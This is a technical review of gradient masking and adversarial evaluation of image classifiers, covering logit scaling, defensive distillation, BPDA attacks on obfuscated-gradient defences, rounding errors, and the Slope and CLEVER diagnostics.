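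The practical remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images drops. Pan combined this with a stronger one-step method that collapsed in half of its runs without the reset. With the reset, none of four runs collapsed, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45 percent. The reset does not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too.

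*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden response triggered by a particular pattern in the input. An FGSM perturbation depends on the image's true label, so it can contain a clue to that label. On this view, the network learns to recognise the perturbation and use the clue, so it classifies FGSM examples correctly without learning to resist other attacks. The paper reports patterns that distinguish the classes across images, as one would expect from such triggers, and proposes remedies borrowed from backdoor removal, such as fine-tuning the affected weights.

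The accuracy figures only partly fit this account. After the collapse, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's network classified 86.7 percent of FGSM examples correctly, about the same as its accuracy on clean images. In Pan's experiment, accuracy rose to 86 percent under a short PGD attack of three 2/255 steps. But Li and Yu's collapsed network was 10 points less accurate under FGSM than on clean images, so any clue in the perturbation did not fully offset the harm.

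A backdoor would also be compatible with the loss of local linearity. A network that recognises a pattern of at most 8/255 per colour value has to respond strongly to faint, fine-grained changes. The Laplace filter in the four-filter network does this, and the same sensitivity makes the gradient at the clean image useless a short distance away.

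## When does a small gradient hide a vulnerable network?

After FGSM training collapses, a single gradient is unreliable for attacking the network, but PGD still succeeds. Some networks have gradients so small or erratic that PGD fails too, even though adversarial examples exist within the budget. This is called gradient masking. The simplest way to produce it is to multiply a network's logits by a constant.

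### Multiplying the logits

Suppose a two-class network classifies an image correctly with a margin of 2. Suppose also that the margin is linear in the pixels within the attack budget, and that its gradient has an L1 norm of 100. An attack of 8/255 can then lower the margin by 3.14, to −1.14, so the network mislabels the image.

Now multiply both logits by a constant c. The larger logit remains the larger one for every image, so no decision changes and exactly the same attacks succeed. But the L1 norm of the cross-entropy gradient becomes

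c × 100 × 1/(1 + e^(2c))

The last factor is the probability of the wrong class, which shrinks exponentially as c grows. At c = 10, the gradient is about six million times smaller than at c = 1.

| Logits multiplied by | Probability of the wrong class | Predicted rise in loss at 8/255 | Actual rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 11.4 |
| 100 | 1 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁸⁵ | 113.7 |

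At c = 10, the first-order estimate of the damage is useless, but PGD can still work because it uses only the signs of the gradient, and a tiny gradient has the same signs as a large one. At c = 100, PGD fails too. Networks usually compute with 32-bit numbers, whose smallest positive value is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. Anything much smaller is rounded to zero, so the computed gradient is exactly zero and PGD does not move. With a margin of 2, this happens once c exceeds about 52. Starting from a random point helps only if the network is less confident there.

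Rounding can also change the gradient's direction before the whole gradient vanishes. The cross-entropy gradient has one part that raises the wrong logit and another that lowers the true class's logit. The second part is proportional to 1 minus the true class's probability. At c = 10, that probability rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the second part becomes zero.

The CW loss avoids both problems because it is a difference of logits and involves no exponentials. Multiplying the logits by c multiplies its gradient by c and leaves the signs unchanged. Scaling also doesn't affect the first-order estimate of the distance to the decision boundary, which is the margin divided by the L1 norm of its gradient. Here that is 2/100, or about 5/255, whatever the value of c. This ratio is therefore a safer basis for comparing networks than the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, but it is still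 unreliable if the logits themselves have useless gradients.

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues published in 2016, has much the same effect as multiplying the logits. During training, the defender divides the logits by a constant, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. The network learns to produce larger logits to compensate. A second network is then trained the same way, with the first network's probabilities as its labels. At test time the defender stops dividing, so the second network's logits are too large by a factor of roughly the temperature. A temperature of 100 therefore resembles c = 100 in the worked example.

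Carlini and Wagner's attack defeated distillation because its objective used the logits. In *Slope*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues repeated the comparison on MNIST. The distilled network's cross-entropy gradients were zero, and PGD on that loss left its accuracy high even at budgets up to 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1. No classifier can be robust at a budget of 0.5, so the attack must have failed. When they attacked the logits instead, the gradients became useful again.

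### Defences that obfuscate gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers claimed that all nine could withstand attackers who know everything about the network, but none came with a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that results from the design of the defence. The paper's new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, within the budgets that the designers had chosen.

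Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, usually because the defence includes an operation that has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, was designed to break the linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. It replaces each colour value with a string of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A very small change to a colour value usually leaves the string unchanged, so the exact derivative is zero almost everywhere and the network would look perfectly robust in a first-order analysis.

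Attackers can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They run the image forward through the real defence, but on the backward pass they replace the operation that blocks the gradient with a similar one that has a derivative. For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced each sudden switch from 0 to 1 with a gradual rise. For defences that clean up an image before classifying it, such as JPEG compression, the output closely resembles the input, so on the backward pass the attacker can treat the clean-up as if it did nothing. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, but over many steps they still lead to adversarial examples. Replacing the operation in the forward pass as well worked far less well, or not at all.

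BPDA at 8/255 reduced thermometer encoding's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0 percent, from the 50 percent its designers had measured. The accuracy of a version with adversarial training fell from 80 to 30 percent. Mądry and colleagues' network, which used adversarial training without the encoding, kept 47 percent accuracy, so the encoding appears to have reduced robustness.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomise the network or its input. Each gradient reflects a single random draw, which changes from one image to the next. An attacker can get around this by averaging the gradients over many draws. One defence randomly switched off units inside the network, and averaging ten gradients per step reduced its accuracy to zero at 8/255. Another randomly resized and padded ImageNet photographs. Averaging reduced its accuracy from 32.8 percent to zero, although its designers had dismissed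 an attack over a larger set of random choices as computationally impossible.

Gradients can vanish or explode when a defence adds a very long computation, such as a generative model that reconstructs the image piece by piece. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the stages, and the product can shrink to almost nothing or become enormous. An exploding gradient would make a first-order analysis overestimate the damage, so masking does not always make a network look safe. Attackers can use BPDA here too, or they can search only among images that the reconstruction would leave unchanged, which removes the need to differentiate through it.

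| Defence | Gradient problem | Dataset | Budget | Accuracy left (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0 |
| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet | 0.005 (L2) | 0 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 5 |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0.031 | 0 |
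| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 9 |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 0.005 (L2) | 55 |
| Adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 47 |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 15 |

Budgets without a label are L-infinity budgets, and 0.031 is the usual budget of 8/255. The L2 budgets are averages per pixel, so they cannot be compared with the L2 budgets elsewhere in this literature. Local intrinsic dimensionality is a method for detecting adversarial examples, and its designers did not intend it as a complete defence.

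Athalye and colleagues only partly broke Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the closest one that a generative model can produce. They found adversarial examples among the model's own images, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The actual defence searches for the closest image imperfectly, and this disrupted the attack on more than half of the digits.

Masking also seems to add little to a defence that already works. Athalye and colleagues combined PixelDefend with adversarial training and found the combination no more robust than adversarial training alone.

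### Masking in ballot classifiers without a defence

Ordinary training can produce the same problem if the task is easy enough. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained networks without defences to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot, using greyscale images of 40 by 50 pixels. Some networks were trained only on clearly blank or filled bubbles, while others were also trained on about 424,000 artificial marks designed to be hard to classify.

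They attacked each network with APGD, the adaptive version of PGD used in AutoAttack, once on the cross-entropy loss and once on the CW loss. Each test began with 1,000 clear bubbles that the network classified correctly. For a ResNet-20, a small residual network, the two losses gave very different results:

| Budget | Trained with hard marks, cross-entropy (percent) | Trained with hard marks, CW loss (percent) | Trained on clear bubbles, cross-entropy (percent) | Trained on clear bubbles, CW loss (percent) |
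|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 16.8 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 8/255 | 30.4 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 16/255 | 64.7 | 0 | 100 | 99.5 |
| 64/255 | 64.5 | 0 | 100 | 50.0 |
| 255/255 | 64.4 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

A budget of 255/255 places no limit on the attacker, who can turn a blank bubble into a filled one. Even so, the cross-entropy attack left one network with 64.4 percent accuracy and the other with 100 percent. On the network trained with hard marks, the attack became less effective as the budget grew from 4/255 to 16/255.

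Mahmood and colleagues traced the failure to 32-bit arithmetic. For one mark that produced a zero gradient, the ResNet-20's two logits were 49.2 and −48.6. The wrong class's probability should have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but the computation returned zero. A similar mark with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 gave a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶ and a usable gradient. A value of 3 × 10⁻⁴³ is just within the range that 32-bit numbers can represent at reduced precision, so the exact point of failure probably depends on the hardware and software. Both logit pairs arose because the network was very confident about an easy decision, not because anyone deliberately rescaled its outputs.

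A zero gradient was also a poor indicator of robustness in the two networks. In a separate test with PGD, the ResNet-20 trained on clear bubbles had a gradient of exactly zero at the first step for all 1,000 clear bubbles. It still resisted the CW-loss attack at 8/255, perhaps because blank and filled bubbles look so different. The network trained with hard marks had a zero gradient for 179 of 1,000 bubbles, and every image failed at 4/255.

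### Rounding errors at 8/255

Limited numerical precision can also erase the gradients of CIFAR-10 networks. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, derive an upper bound on the relative error that rounding introduces into the cross-entropy gradient. Until the attack succeeds, the useful part of that gradient is proportional to the total probability the network assigns to the wrong classes. The rounding error has a fixed maximum, so its relative size can grow as that probability falls. If the useful part becomes too small to represent, the relative error is 100 percent.

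To fix this, they rescale the logits before each step of the attack. They divide them by the gap between the two highest, then multiply by a number t, chosen to make the useful part of the gradient as large as possible. An earlier version fixed t at 1. With two classes, the best t is about 1.28, and t = 1 already gives 97 percent of the largest possible gradient. This helps explain why the new version improved only slightly on the old one.

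PGD ran for 100 steps on 15 robust CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. With the cross-entropy loss, one ResNet-18 built with neural level sets kept 79.12 percent accuracy, 2 points below its accuracy on clean images. Changing to the CW loss lowered this to 40.07 percent, rescaling the logits gave 40.12 percent, and AutoAttack gave 39.77 percent. Almost all of the apparent robustness above 40 percent was therefore due to the choice of loss.

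For the other 14 networks, rescaling lowered the measured accuracy by 0.6 to 3.2 points compared with plain cross-entropy. Yu and colleagues attribute these drops to smaller rounding errors too, but that seems doubtful for networks with modest margins. At a margin of 2, rounding changes the wrong class's share of the gradient by less than one part in a million. Rescaling also changes how much weight the loss gives each wrong class, even in exact arithmetic. Running the plain cross-entropy attack with 64-bit numbers would help separate the two explanations.

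Some forms of masking remain after rescaling. A network trained with the MMA method kept 47.05 percent accuracy under the rescaled attack but only 39.76 percent under AutoAttack.

### Checks for masking

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make an evaluator suspect masked gradients:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. The iterative attack is probably stuck at a point where the loss has stopped rising.
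- An attack that does not use the network's gradients succeeds more often than one that does. An attacker who knows more should never do worse.
- Some images survive an attack with an unlimited budget.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. They suggest trying at least 100,000 points per image.
- Increasing the budget does not increase the success rate.

Thermometer encoding with adversarial training failed the second check before anyone had designed an attack for it. Its accuracy was 80 percent under its designers' attack, which used the network's details, but only 67 percent on adversarial examples made for a different network. The ballot classifiers failed the checks on unlimited and increasing budgets.

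Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that a network can pass all five checks and still have masked gradients, so they also ask defenders to design an attack specifically for the finished defence. The same caution applies to scores, such as CLEVER, that estimate robustness from gradients without running an attack.

Pintor and colleagues propose a diagnostic, called Slope, that uses the first-order prediction itself. The evaluator takes one step of size η in the direction that the gradient recommends and calculates

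S = predicted rise in loss / actual rise in loss

For an L-infinity step, the predicted rise in loss is η‖g‖₁. The metric equals 1 when the loss rises exactly as predicted. A value between 0 and 1 means the attack raised the loss more than predicted. Pintor and colleagues treat zero or a negative value as the warning sign, because the gradient is absent or leads the attacker to a lower loss.

They illustrate the diagnostic with one image for each of several models. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an S of 0.26, so its loss rose almost four times as much as predicted. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had an S of 1.19, so its loss rose by 84 percent of the prediction. The distilled MNIST network had an S of 0.000 with the cross-entropy loss and 1.003 with its logits. The k-WTA network, which passes on only the strongest responses in each layer, had an S of −0.002, so its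 loss fell by about 500 times the predicted rise.

The sign of S indicates whether the gradient is useful to an attacker, but S can be positive even when the gradient predicts the rise in loss very poorly. In the worked example, multiplying the logits by 10 gives a positive S of about 6 × 10⁻⁹. PGD would succeed, but the actual rise in loss is more than 100 million times the predicted one. A large positive value is also suspect, although Pintor and colleagues count any value of 1 or more as ideal. An S of 100 would mean that the loss rose by only 1 percent of the prediction.

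They tested L-infinity steps only up to 0.01, or about 2.6/255. A gradient that is reliable over that distance could be unreliable for an attacker taking larger steps, as happens in catastrophic overfitting. Computing S with a full step of 8/255 would be a more relevant test at the standard budget.

### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, report a case in which several of these checks matter. They trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. Half the time, the network picks a class at random according to its predicted probabilities. The other half, it picks from all the classes with equal chances, so that it keeps exploring. It receives a reward of 1 if the choice is correct. Training a six-layer convolutional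 network on CIFAR-10 this way took 2,000 passes through the data, compared with 100 for ordinary training.

The gradient's average L2 norm at clean images was 1.95 for the RL network and 2.16 for the ordinary one, a difference of only 10 percent. The networks differed much more in how the gradient's direction changed during a PGD attack. The cosine between one step's gradient and the next was about 0.8 for the ordinary network but about −0.2 for the RL network, so successive steps against the RL network partly undid each other. The gradient's norm during the attack was also smaller for the RL network, at about 0.1 compared with 0.6.

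Their headline result is that RL raised accuracy under PGD from 5 to 56 percent. That attack used an L2 budget of 7.0, which is 14 times the usual one. The following table also includes networks whose training combined either method with adversarial examples of up to 3/255:

| Accuracy (percent) | Ordinary | RL | Ordinary with adversarial training | RL with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
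| PGD, L2 budget of 7.0 | 5.00 | 55.77 | 4.96 | 48.63 |
| Examples made for the ordinary network, same budget | 5.81 | 8.29 | 9.53 | 30.88 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 13.35 | 15.76 | 25.08 | 38.49 |
| PGD, 16/255 | 0.29 | 4.18 | 1.44 | 8.49 |
| AutoAttack | 11.60 | 11.96 | 19.55 | 32.41 |

The figures for the L-infinity budgets show that the headline result can't be real robustness. Changing every colour value by 16/255 produces a change with an L2 length of only 3.5, so the L2 budget of 7.0 allows every change that the 16/255 budget allows. PGD at 16/255 reduced the RL network's accuracy to 4.18 percent, so its true accuracy at the L2 budget is no higher than that. The L2 attack missed adversarial examples for more than half of the test images.

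Other attacks lead to the same conclusion. Adversarial examples made for the ordinary network, without using the RL network's gradients, reduced the RL network's accuracy to 8.29 percent. After AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free Square Attack, the RL network's accuracy was only 0.4 points higher than the ordinary network's. Zou and colleagues accept that RL makes adversarial examples harder to find but does not remove them.

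The paper gives the budget for the AutoAttack tests as 7.0 without naming a norm. It may have been 7/255, since the accuracies are close to those under PGD at 8/255. The reported figures also seem to be cumulative, with each showing the accuracy left after another attack in the sequence. If so, Square Attack's separate contribution is unknown.

Zou and colleagues explain the gap between the L2 and L-infinity results by the fact that an L-infinity attack uses only the signs of the gradient. They think RL mainly disrupts the information that the signs leave out. The smaller gradient norm is unlikely to explain the gap, because their L2 attack rescales each step to a fixed length. A negative cosine between successive gradients could instead mean that the attack was stepping back and forth across a peak in the loss, in which case smaller steps might have helped.

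Here, the average gradient norm at clean images was a better guide to the two networks' relative robustness than PGD was. The norm differed by only 10 percent between the networks, and their accuracies under AutoAttack were almost equal. The indicators that differed sharply, such as the cosine, were more useful for explaining why PGD had failed than for judging how robust the network was.

The combination of RL and adversarial training is more robust, with a lead of almost 13 points over adversarial training alone under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. But its gradients are masked too, since its accuracy at the L2 budget was 48.63 percent under direct attack and only 22.56 percent on examples made for the ordinary adversarially trained network. The lead under AutoAttack was also only about 1 point on CIFAR-100 and on a 100-class version of ImageNet. Zou and colleagues did not test an attack designed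 for RL-trained networks, and they note that one might reveal further weaknesses.

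## Can gradients tell which images and models an attack will defeat?

A gradient norm measures how fast an attack can push an image towards a wrong label. Whether the attack succeeds within its budget also depends on the image's margin.

Suppose the gradient of the margin has an L1 norm of 100 at two images with margins of 2 and 8. If the margin is linear, an attack of 8/255 lowers both margins by 3.14, so the first image fails and the second survives. A third image has a gradient norm of 20 and a margin of 0.3. The attack lowers its margin by 0.63, so this image fails too. A ranking by gradient norm alone would rate the third image safer than the second.

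### The linear estimate of distance

An L-infinity attack of size ε lowers the margin m by about ε‖∇m‖₁, where ∇m is the margin's gradient, so the distance to the decision boundary is about

m / ‖∇m‖₁

For the first image, the estimate is 2/100 = 0.02, or 5.1/255, so an attack at 8/255 should succeed. The estimates for the other two are 20.4/255 and 3.8/255, which put all three images in the right order.

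With more than two classes, each wrong class has its own boundary, and the nearest may not belong to the class with the second-highest logit. Suppose one wrong class's logit trails the true class's by 2, with a gradient norm of 100, and another's trails by 3, with a gradient norm of 200. Dividing each gap by its gradient norm gives linear distances of 5.1/255 and 3.8/255, so the attacker should target the second class, even though its logit is lower.

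Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, turned this estimate into an attack that looks for the smallest successful change:

1. For every wrong class, divide the gap between the true class's logit and that class's logit by the norm of the gap's gradient.
2. Choose the class with the smallest result.
3. Move the image exactly as far as the linear estimate says is necessary to reach that class's boundary.
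4. If the label has not changed, repeat from the new point.

Finally, the attack multiplies the total change by 1.02 so that the image crosses the boundary instead of stopping on it. The first pass is a first-order analysis, and later passes correct it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fewer than three passes were usually enough. This suggests that the first estimate was a reasonable guide for the undefended networks of the time, over the short distances the attack covers. However, they don't report how much the later passes changed that estimate.

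DeepFool found short distances on two CIFAR-10 networks, with average L-infinity changes of 0.008 and 0.015 of the image's largest colour value. These are at most about 2/255 and 4/255 if colour values run from 0 to 1. FGSM's figures were 0.024 and 0.028. The comparison somewhat favours DeepFool, because its figure is an average over images, while FGSM's is the single step size that fooled 90 percent of them.

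The choice of attack also affected conclusions about training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned one of the CIFAR-10 networks on FGSM examples and tracked its robustness with both FGSM and DeepFool. FGSM exaggerated the benefit and missed a loss of robustness that DeepFool detected after the first extra epoch.

Pure black and pure white pixels can make the estimate too low. If a quarter of the gradient's L1 norm belongs to pixels that can't move in the harmful direction, the usable norm in the first example is 75 instead of 100, and the distance grows from 5.1/255 to 6.8/255.

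### Turning the estimate into a guarantee

The linear estimate can be too high or too low, because the gradient may change on the way to the boundary. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, replaced the gradient at the image with the largest gradient anywhere nearby. For two classes, their theorem says that no change smaller than

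min(R, m / largest ‖∇m‖ within distance R)

can alter the label. For an L-infinity budget, the gradient norm is the L1 norm. With more classes, the guarantee is the smallest such value over all the wrong ones.

The proof follows the margin along the straight line from the clean image to the attacked one. The margin drops by its average slope along this line times the length of the change. No slope can exceed the largest gradient norm in the region, so the margin can't reach zero until the change is at least m divided by that norm. The minimum with R is necessary because the largest norm is taken only over changes up to size R.

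The largest gradient norm is a local Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a function can change within a region. The choice of region involves a compromise, since a small R limits the guarantee directly and a large R may include steeper gradients. Suppose m is 2 and the gradient norm is 100 at the image itself:

| Distance searched, R | Largest gradient norm found | m divided by that norm | Guaranteed distance |
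|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 120 | 4.3/255 | 3/255 |
| 4/255 | 125 | 4.1/255 | 4/255 |
| 8/255 | 150 | 3.4/255 | 3.4/255 |

The best guarantee here is about 4/255, compared with a linear estimate of 5.1/255. The guarantee can never exceed the linear estimate, because the region always includes the clean image. The theorem therefore can't guarantee robustness at 8/255 for an image whose linear estimate is below that, although the image may still be robust if the gradient shrinks away from the clean image. For a linear classifier, the guarantee and the linear estimate both equal the exact distance.

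Hein and Andriushchenko argue against using one Lipschitz constant for the whole space of images. An ideal classifier would be nearly flat within each class and change sharply between classes, so a global constant would describe only the sharp transitions. They also bound the gradient of the difference between two logits rather than each logit's gradient separately. In their experiments, the local bounds were up to 8 times smaller than those from global constants.

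The largest gradient is hard to find. Hein and Andriushchenko derived an upper bound on it under the L2 norm for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function. With more layers, the same technique requires considering almost every path through the network separately, so the computation grows rapidly.

### CLEVER and gradient masking

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) avoids this computation by sampling. Its score, CLEVER, estimates the guaranteed distance for networks of any depth. The evaluator picks random points around an image, computes the norm of the margin's gradient at each, and keeps the largest value from each batch. The true maximum is probably larger than any of these values, so the evaluator fits a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end, to them. The estimated upper end is used as the largest gradient norm, as the review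 *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains. The score is the margin divided by this estimate.

CLEVER uses many gradients, whereas a first-order analysis uses one, and rescaling the logits doesn't change the CLEVER score. Its extrapolation from the sampled gradients is less reliable, because an image has thousands of colour values and random points may never reach the few directions in which the gradient becomes large. If they don't, the fitted distribution can't account for those gradients.

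Goodfellow objected in a 2018 note, *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, that an estimate of a lower bound is not a lower bound. For example, a network that rounds every colour value to one of 16 levels before classifying the image has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. The sampled gradients therefore suggest that the margin can't change, and CLEVER gives the highest score the search region allows. An attacker can still change the label by moving colour values across the rounding thresholds.

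Later that year, in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) combined the score with BPDA, which, on the backward pass, replaces any operation that lacks a useful derivative. They tested the combination on a 121-layer network trained on ImageNet. They also derived a second guarantee, for twice-differentiable classifiers, and a second-order CLEVER score to estimate it.

BPDA resolves the objection for a rounding step the evaluator knows about. The evaluator still has to notice that something is masking the gradient and choose a suitable replacement. Goodfellow's more general point still holds, because the corrected score is an estimate from samples. CLEVER may be useful for comparing images or networks, but a score above 8/255 doesn't prove that an image is safe at 8/255.

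### What the loss gradient reveals about the margin

Most published gradient norms are for the cross-entropy loss, not the margin. With two classes, the loss gradient's norm is the margin gradient's norm multiplied by the probability the model gives the wrong class, so it shrinks relative to the margin gradient's norm as the margin rises. If the margin gradient has a norm of 100, the loss gradient has a norm of 88 for a misclassified image with a margin of −2, 12 for a correctly classified image with a margin of 2, and 0.03 for one with a margin of 8.

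A large loss gradient can therefore indicate an image that is easy to attack, even if every image has equally sensitive logits. In that case the gradient norm mainly measures confidence, which can be read from the network's output without computing a gradient.

### Gradient norms of published ImageNet models

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the L1 norm of the loss gradient on 10,000 ImageNet images for six published networks. They also split the images by whether PGD with 10 steps at 4/255 left the network with the right label:

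| Network and training | AutoAttack accuracy (percent) | PGD-10 accuracy (percent) | Norm, all images | Norm where PGD fails | Norm where PGD succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.00 | 0.25 | 3,013 | 0.030 | 3,021 |
| Swin-B, ordinary | 0.00 | 2.77 | 3,892 | 546 | 3,983 |
| Swin-L, ordinary | 0.00 | 2.07 | 2,408 | 286 | 2,453 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 34.96 | 39.98 | 56.82 | 11.78 | 86.82 |
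| Swin-B, adversarial | 56.16 | 59.25 | 37.42 | 10.96 | 75.90 |
| Swin-L, adversarial | 59.56 | 61.33 | 33.73 | 7.08 | 75.64 |

The ordinary Swin-B has an average gradient about 100 times as large as the adversarially trained one. The difference also shows on single images. For five photographs that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues use as illustrations, the gradient norms lie between 1,312 and 5,930 on ordinary networks and between 4 and 279 on networks trained adversarially or with a gradient penalty. Gradient norms evidently distinguish the robustly trained networks in this group from the ordinary ones.

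Predicting the rise in loss from the gradient norms requires the pixel scale, which the published table does not state. If colour values run from 0 to 1, the formula ε‖g‖₁ predicts that an attack of size 4/255 will raise the adversarially trained Swin-B's loss by 0.59 on average. However, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues divide ε by 0.225 in their training objective, which suggests they compute gradients after rescaling the pixels. In that case, the predicted rise would be 2.6.

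The smaller figure seems more plausible. A rise of 2.6 means the true class's probability falls by a typical factor of 14, which is a lot for an attack that lowers this network's accuracy by only 18 points. A rise of 0.59 corresponds to a factor of 1.8. The ratios between networks don't depend on the scale, as long as all six measurements use the same scale.

For the ordinary Swin-B, the predicted rise is 61 on the first scale and 271 on the second, but neither figure is very reliable because the gradient at the clean image may describe only a tiny part of the attack's path. The same study reports the curvature of the loss divided by the length of its gradient, which averages about 10,000 for an ordinary Swin-B and about 2.2 for the adversarially trained one. The reciprocal of this ratio is roughly the distance an image can move in the direction of greatest curvature before the gradient changes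 by its own length. That distance is about 0.0001 for the ordinary network, while a 4/255 attack on a photograph of this size can have an L2 length of 6.1.

### Images that were already misclassified

Within the adversarially trained Swin-B, the average gradient norm is 75.90 where PGD succeeds and 10.96 where it fails. This difference may not show that gradients identify vulnerable images, because the successes include images that the network misclassified before any attack. Weighting the two averages by the network's PGD accuracy gives exactly the overall average of 37.42, so the two groups together must cover all the images, including those misclassified from the start.

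The network misclassifies 23.14 percent of clean images and 40.75 percent of attacked ones. About 57 percent of the images counted as successful attacks were therefore already misclassified before the attack. The share is 60 percent for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 and 56 percent for Swin-L.

The already misclassified images could account for the whole difference. If the images that PGD newly broke had the same average gradient norm as those that survived, 10.96, the already misclassified images would need an average of 125 to produce the reported figure. An average that high is possible. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues plotted the norms separately and found that this network's misclassified images cluster at large values, giving the overall distribution two peaks. The two-class formula also gives larger gradients for misclassified images. With equally sensitive logits, the loss gradient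 is 7.4 times as large at a margin of −2 as at a margin of 2, and the reported ratio is 6.9.

The explanation is probably a mixture, since images that the network barely classifies correctly should have larger loss gradients than those it classifies confidently. A fairer test would use only the images that the network classifies correctly before the attack. PGD breaks 23 percent of those, so a predictor that labeled them all safe would be right 77 percent of the time. A gradient measure has to beat that figure to be useful, and the published averages do not show whether it does.

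Training can also make a small loss gradient a less reliable sign of robustness. On the Swin-B trained with a gradient penalty, many more of the misclassified images had small gradients than on the adversarially trained network, and the distribution lacked the second peak.

The ordinary ResNet-50 shows another way the comparison can mislead. PGD-10 failed on only about 25 of its 10,000 images (0.25 percent), and their average gradient norm was 0.030, about 100,000 times smaller than the average for the other images. A small gradient predicted almost perfectly which images PGD would fail on. But the network's accuracy under AutoAttack was zero, so those images were probably no more robust than the others. PGD may have failed on them only because it had no usable gradient to follow.

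### The ceiling effect

At standard budgets, attacks defeat nearly every image on an undefended network, so there is little variation in outcomes for gradients to predict. The three ordinary networks in the table have average gradient norms from 2,408 to 3,892, and AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of all three to zero. Their small differences in accuracy under PGD-10 don't follow the gradient norms, since the network with the largest average norm has the highest accuracy.

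The DeepFool distances on CIFAR-10 explain why so few images survive. If a typical image on an undefended network lies between 2/255 and 4/255 from the boundary, a budget of 8/255 is two to four times what the attacker needs. The linear estimate could be wrong by a factor of two for most images and still correctly predict that the attack will succeed. It would be right for close to 100 percent of images, as would a rule that called every image vulnerable.

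The ceiling hides differences between undefended networks at one budget, but those differences reappear at smaller budgets or when the evaluator measures the distance for each image. In 2019, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a relation between gradient norms and vulnerability at budgets small enough to avoid the ceiling.

Across all six networks in the table, small gradients accompany high robust accuracy, but most of that pattern comes from the gap between defended and undefended networks. Among the three adversarially trained networks, the order by gradient norm matches the order by AutoAttack accuracy, but with only three networks, this would happen by chance one time in six. Two of the three also share an architecture family, and the ResNet-50 is much less accurate on clean images.

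Closer pairs are harder to rank. The average L2 gradient norm did not distinguish the gradient-penalised Swin-B from its more robust, adversarially trained counterpart.

A large model comparison could settle how well gradients rank networks, but it would need a robustness measure that still separates networks when an attack succeeds on almost every image. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 326 ImageNet models on nine measures of quality, none of which is a gradient norm. Its measure of adversarial robustness is the geometric mean of the accuracies under FGSM and PGD, divided by clean accuracy. Because FGSM is weaker, this measure can separate networks whose accuracy under PGD alone would be near zero. For example, the ordinary ResNet-18 described earlier has 38.0 percent accuracy under FGSM and 0.2 percent under PGD, which gives a geometric mean of 2.8 percent.

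Such a score depends partly on how well FGSM works, and FGSM can work poorly because the loss is curved. Hesse and colleagues report very similar conclusions with AutoAttack. But they mostly compare groups of models, such as those with and without adversarial training, and a score can separate groups well without ranking similar models correctly.

### Predicting from the margin alone

If gradients differ little between images, the logit margin alone should rank the images by vulnerability. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call a network margin-consistent if images with larger logit margins always lie further from the decision boundary. They show that this property is necessary and sufficient for using the logit margin to identify the images that an attack of a given size can defeat.

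According to the linear estimate, a network should be margin-consistent as long as gradient norms don't grow proportionally faster than margins from one image to another. Suppose three images have margins of 2, 3 and 4 and gradient norms of 100, 110 and 130. Their estimated distances are 5.1/255, 7.0/255 and 7.8/255, in the same order as the margins. If the third image's gradient norm were 250 instead, its distance would be 4.1/255, the smallest of the three, and the network would no longer be margin-consistent.

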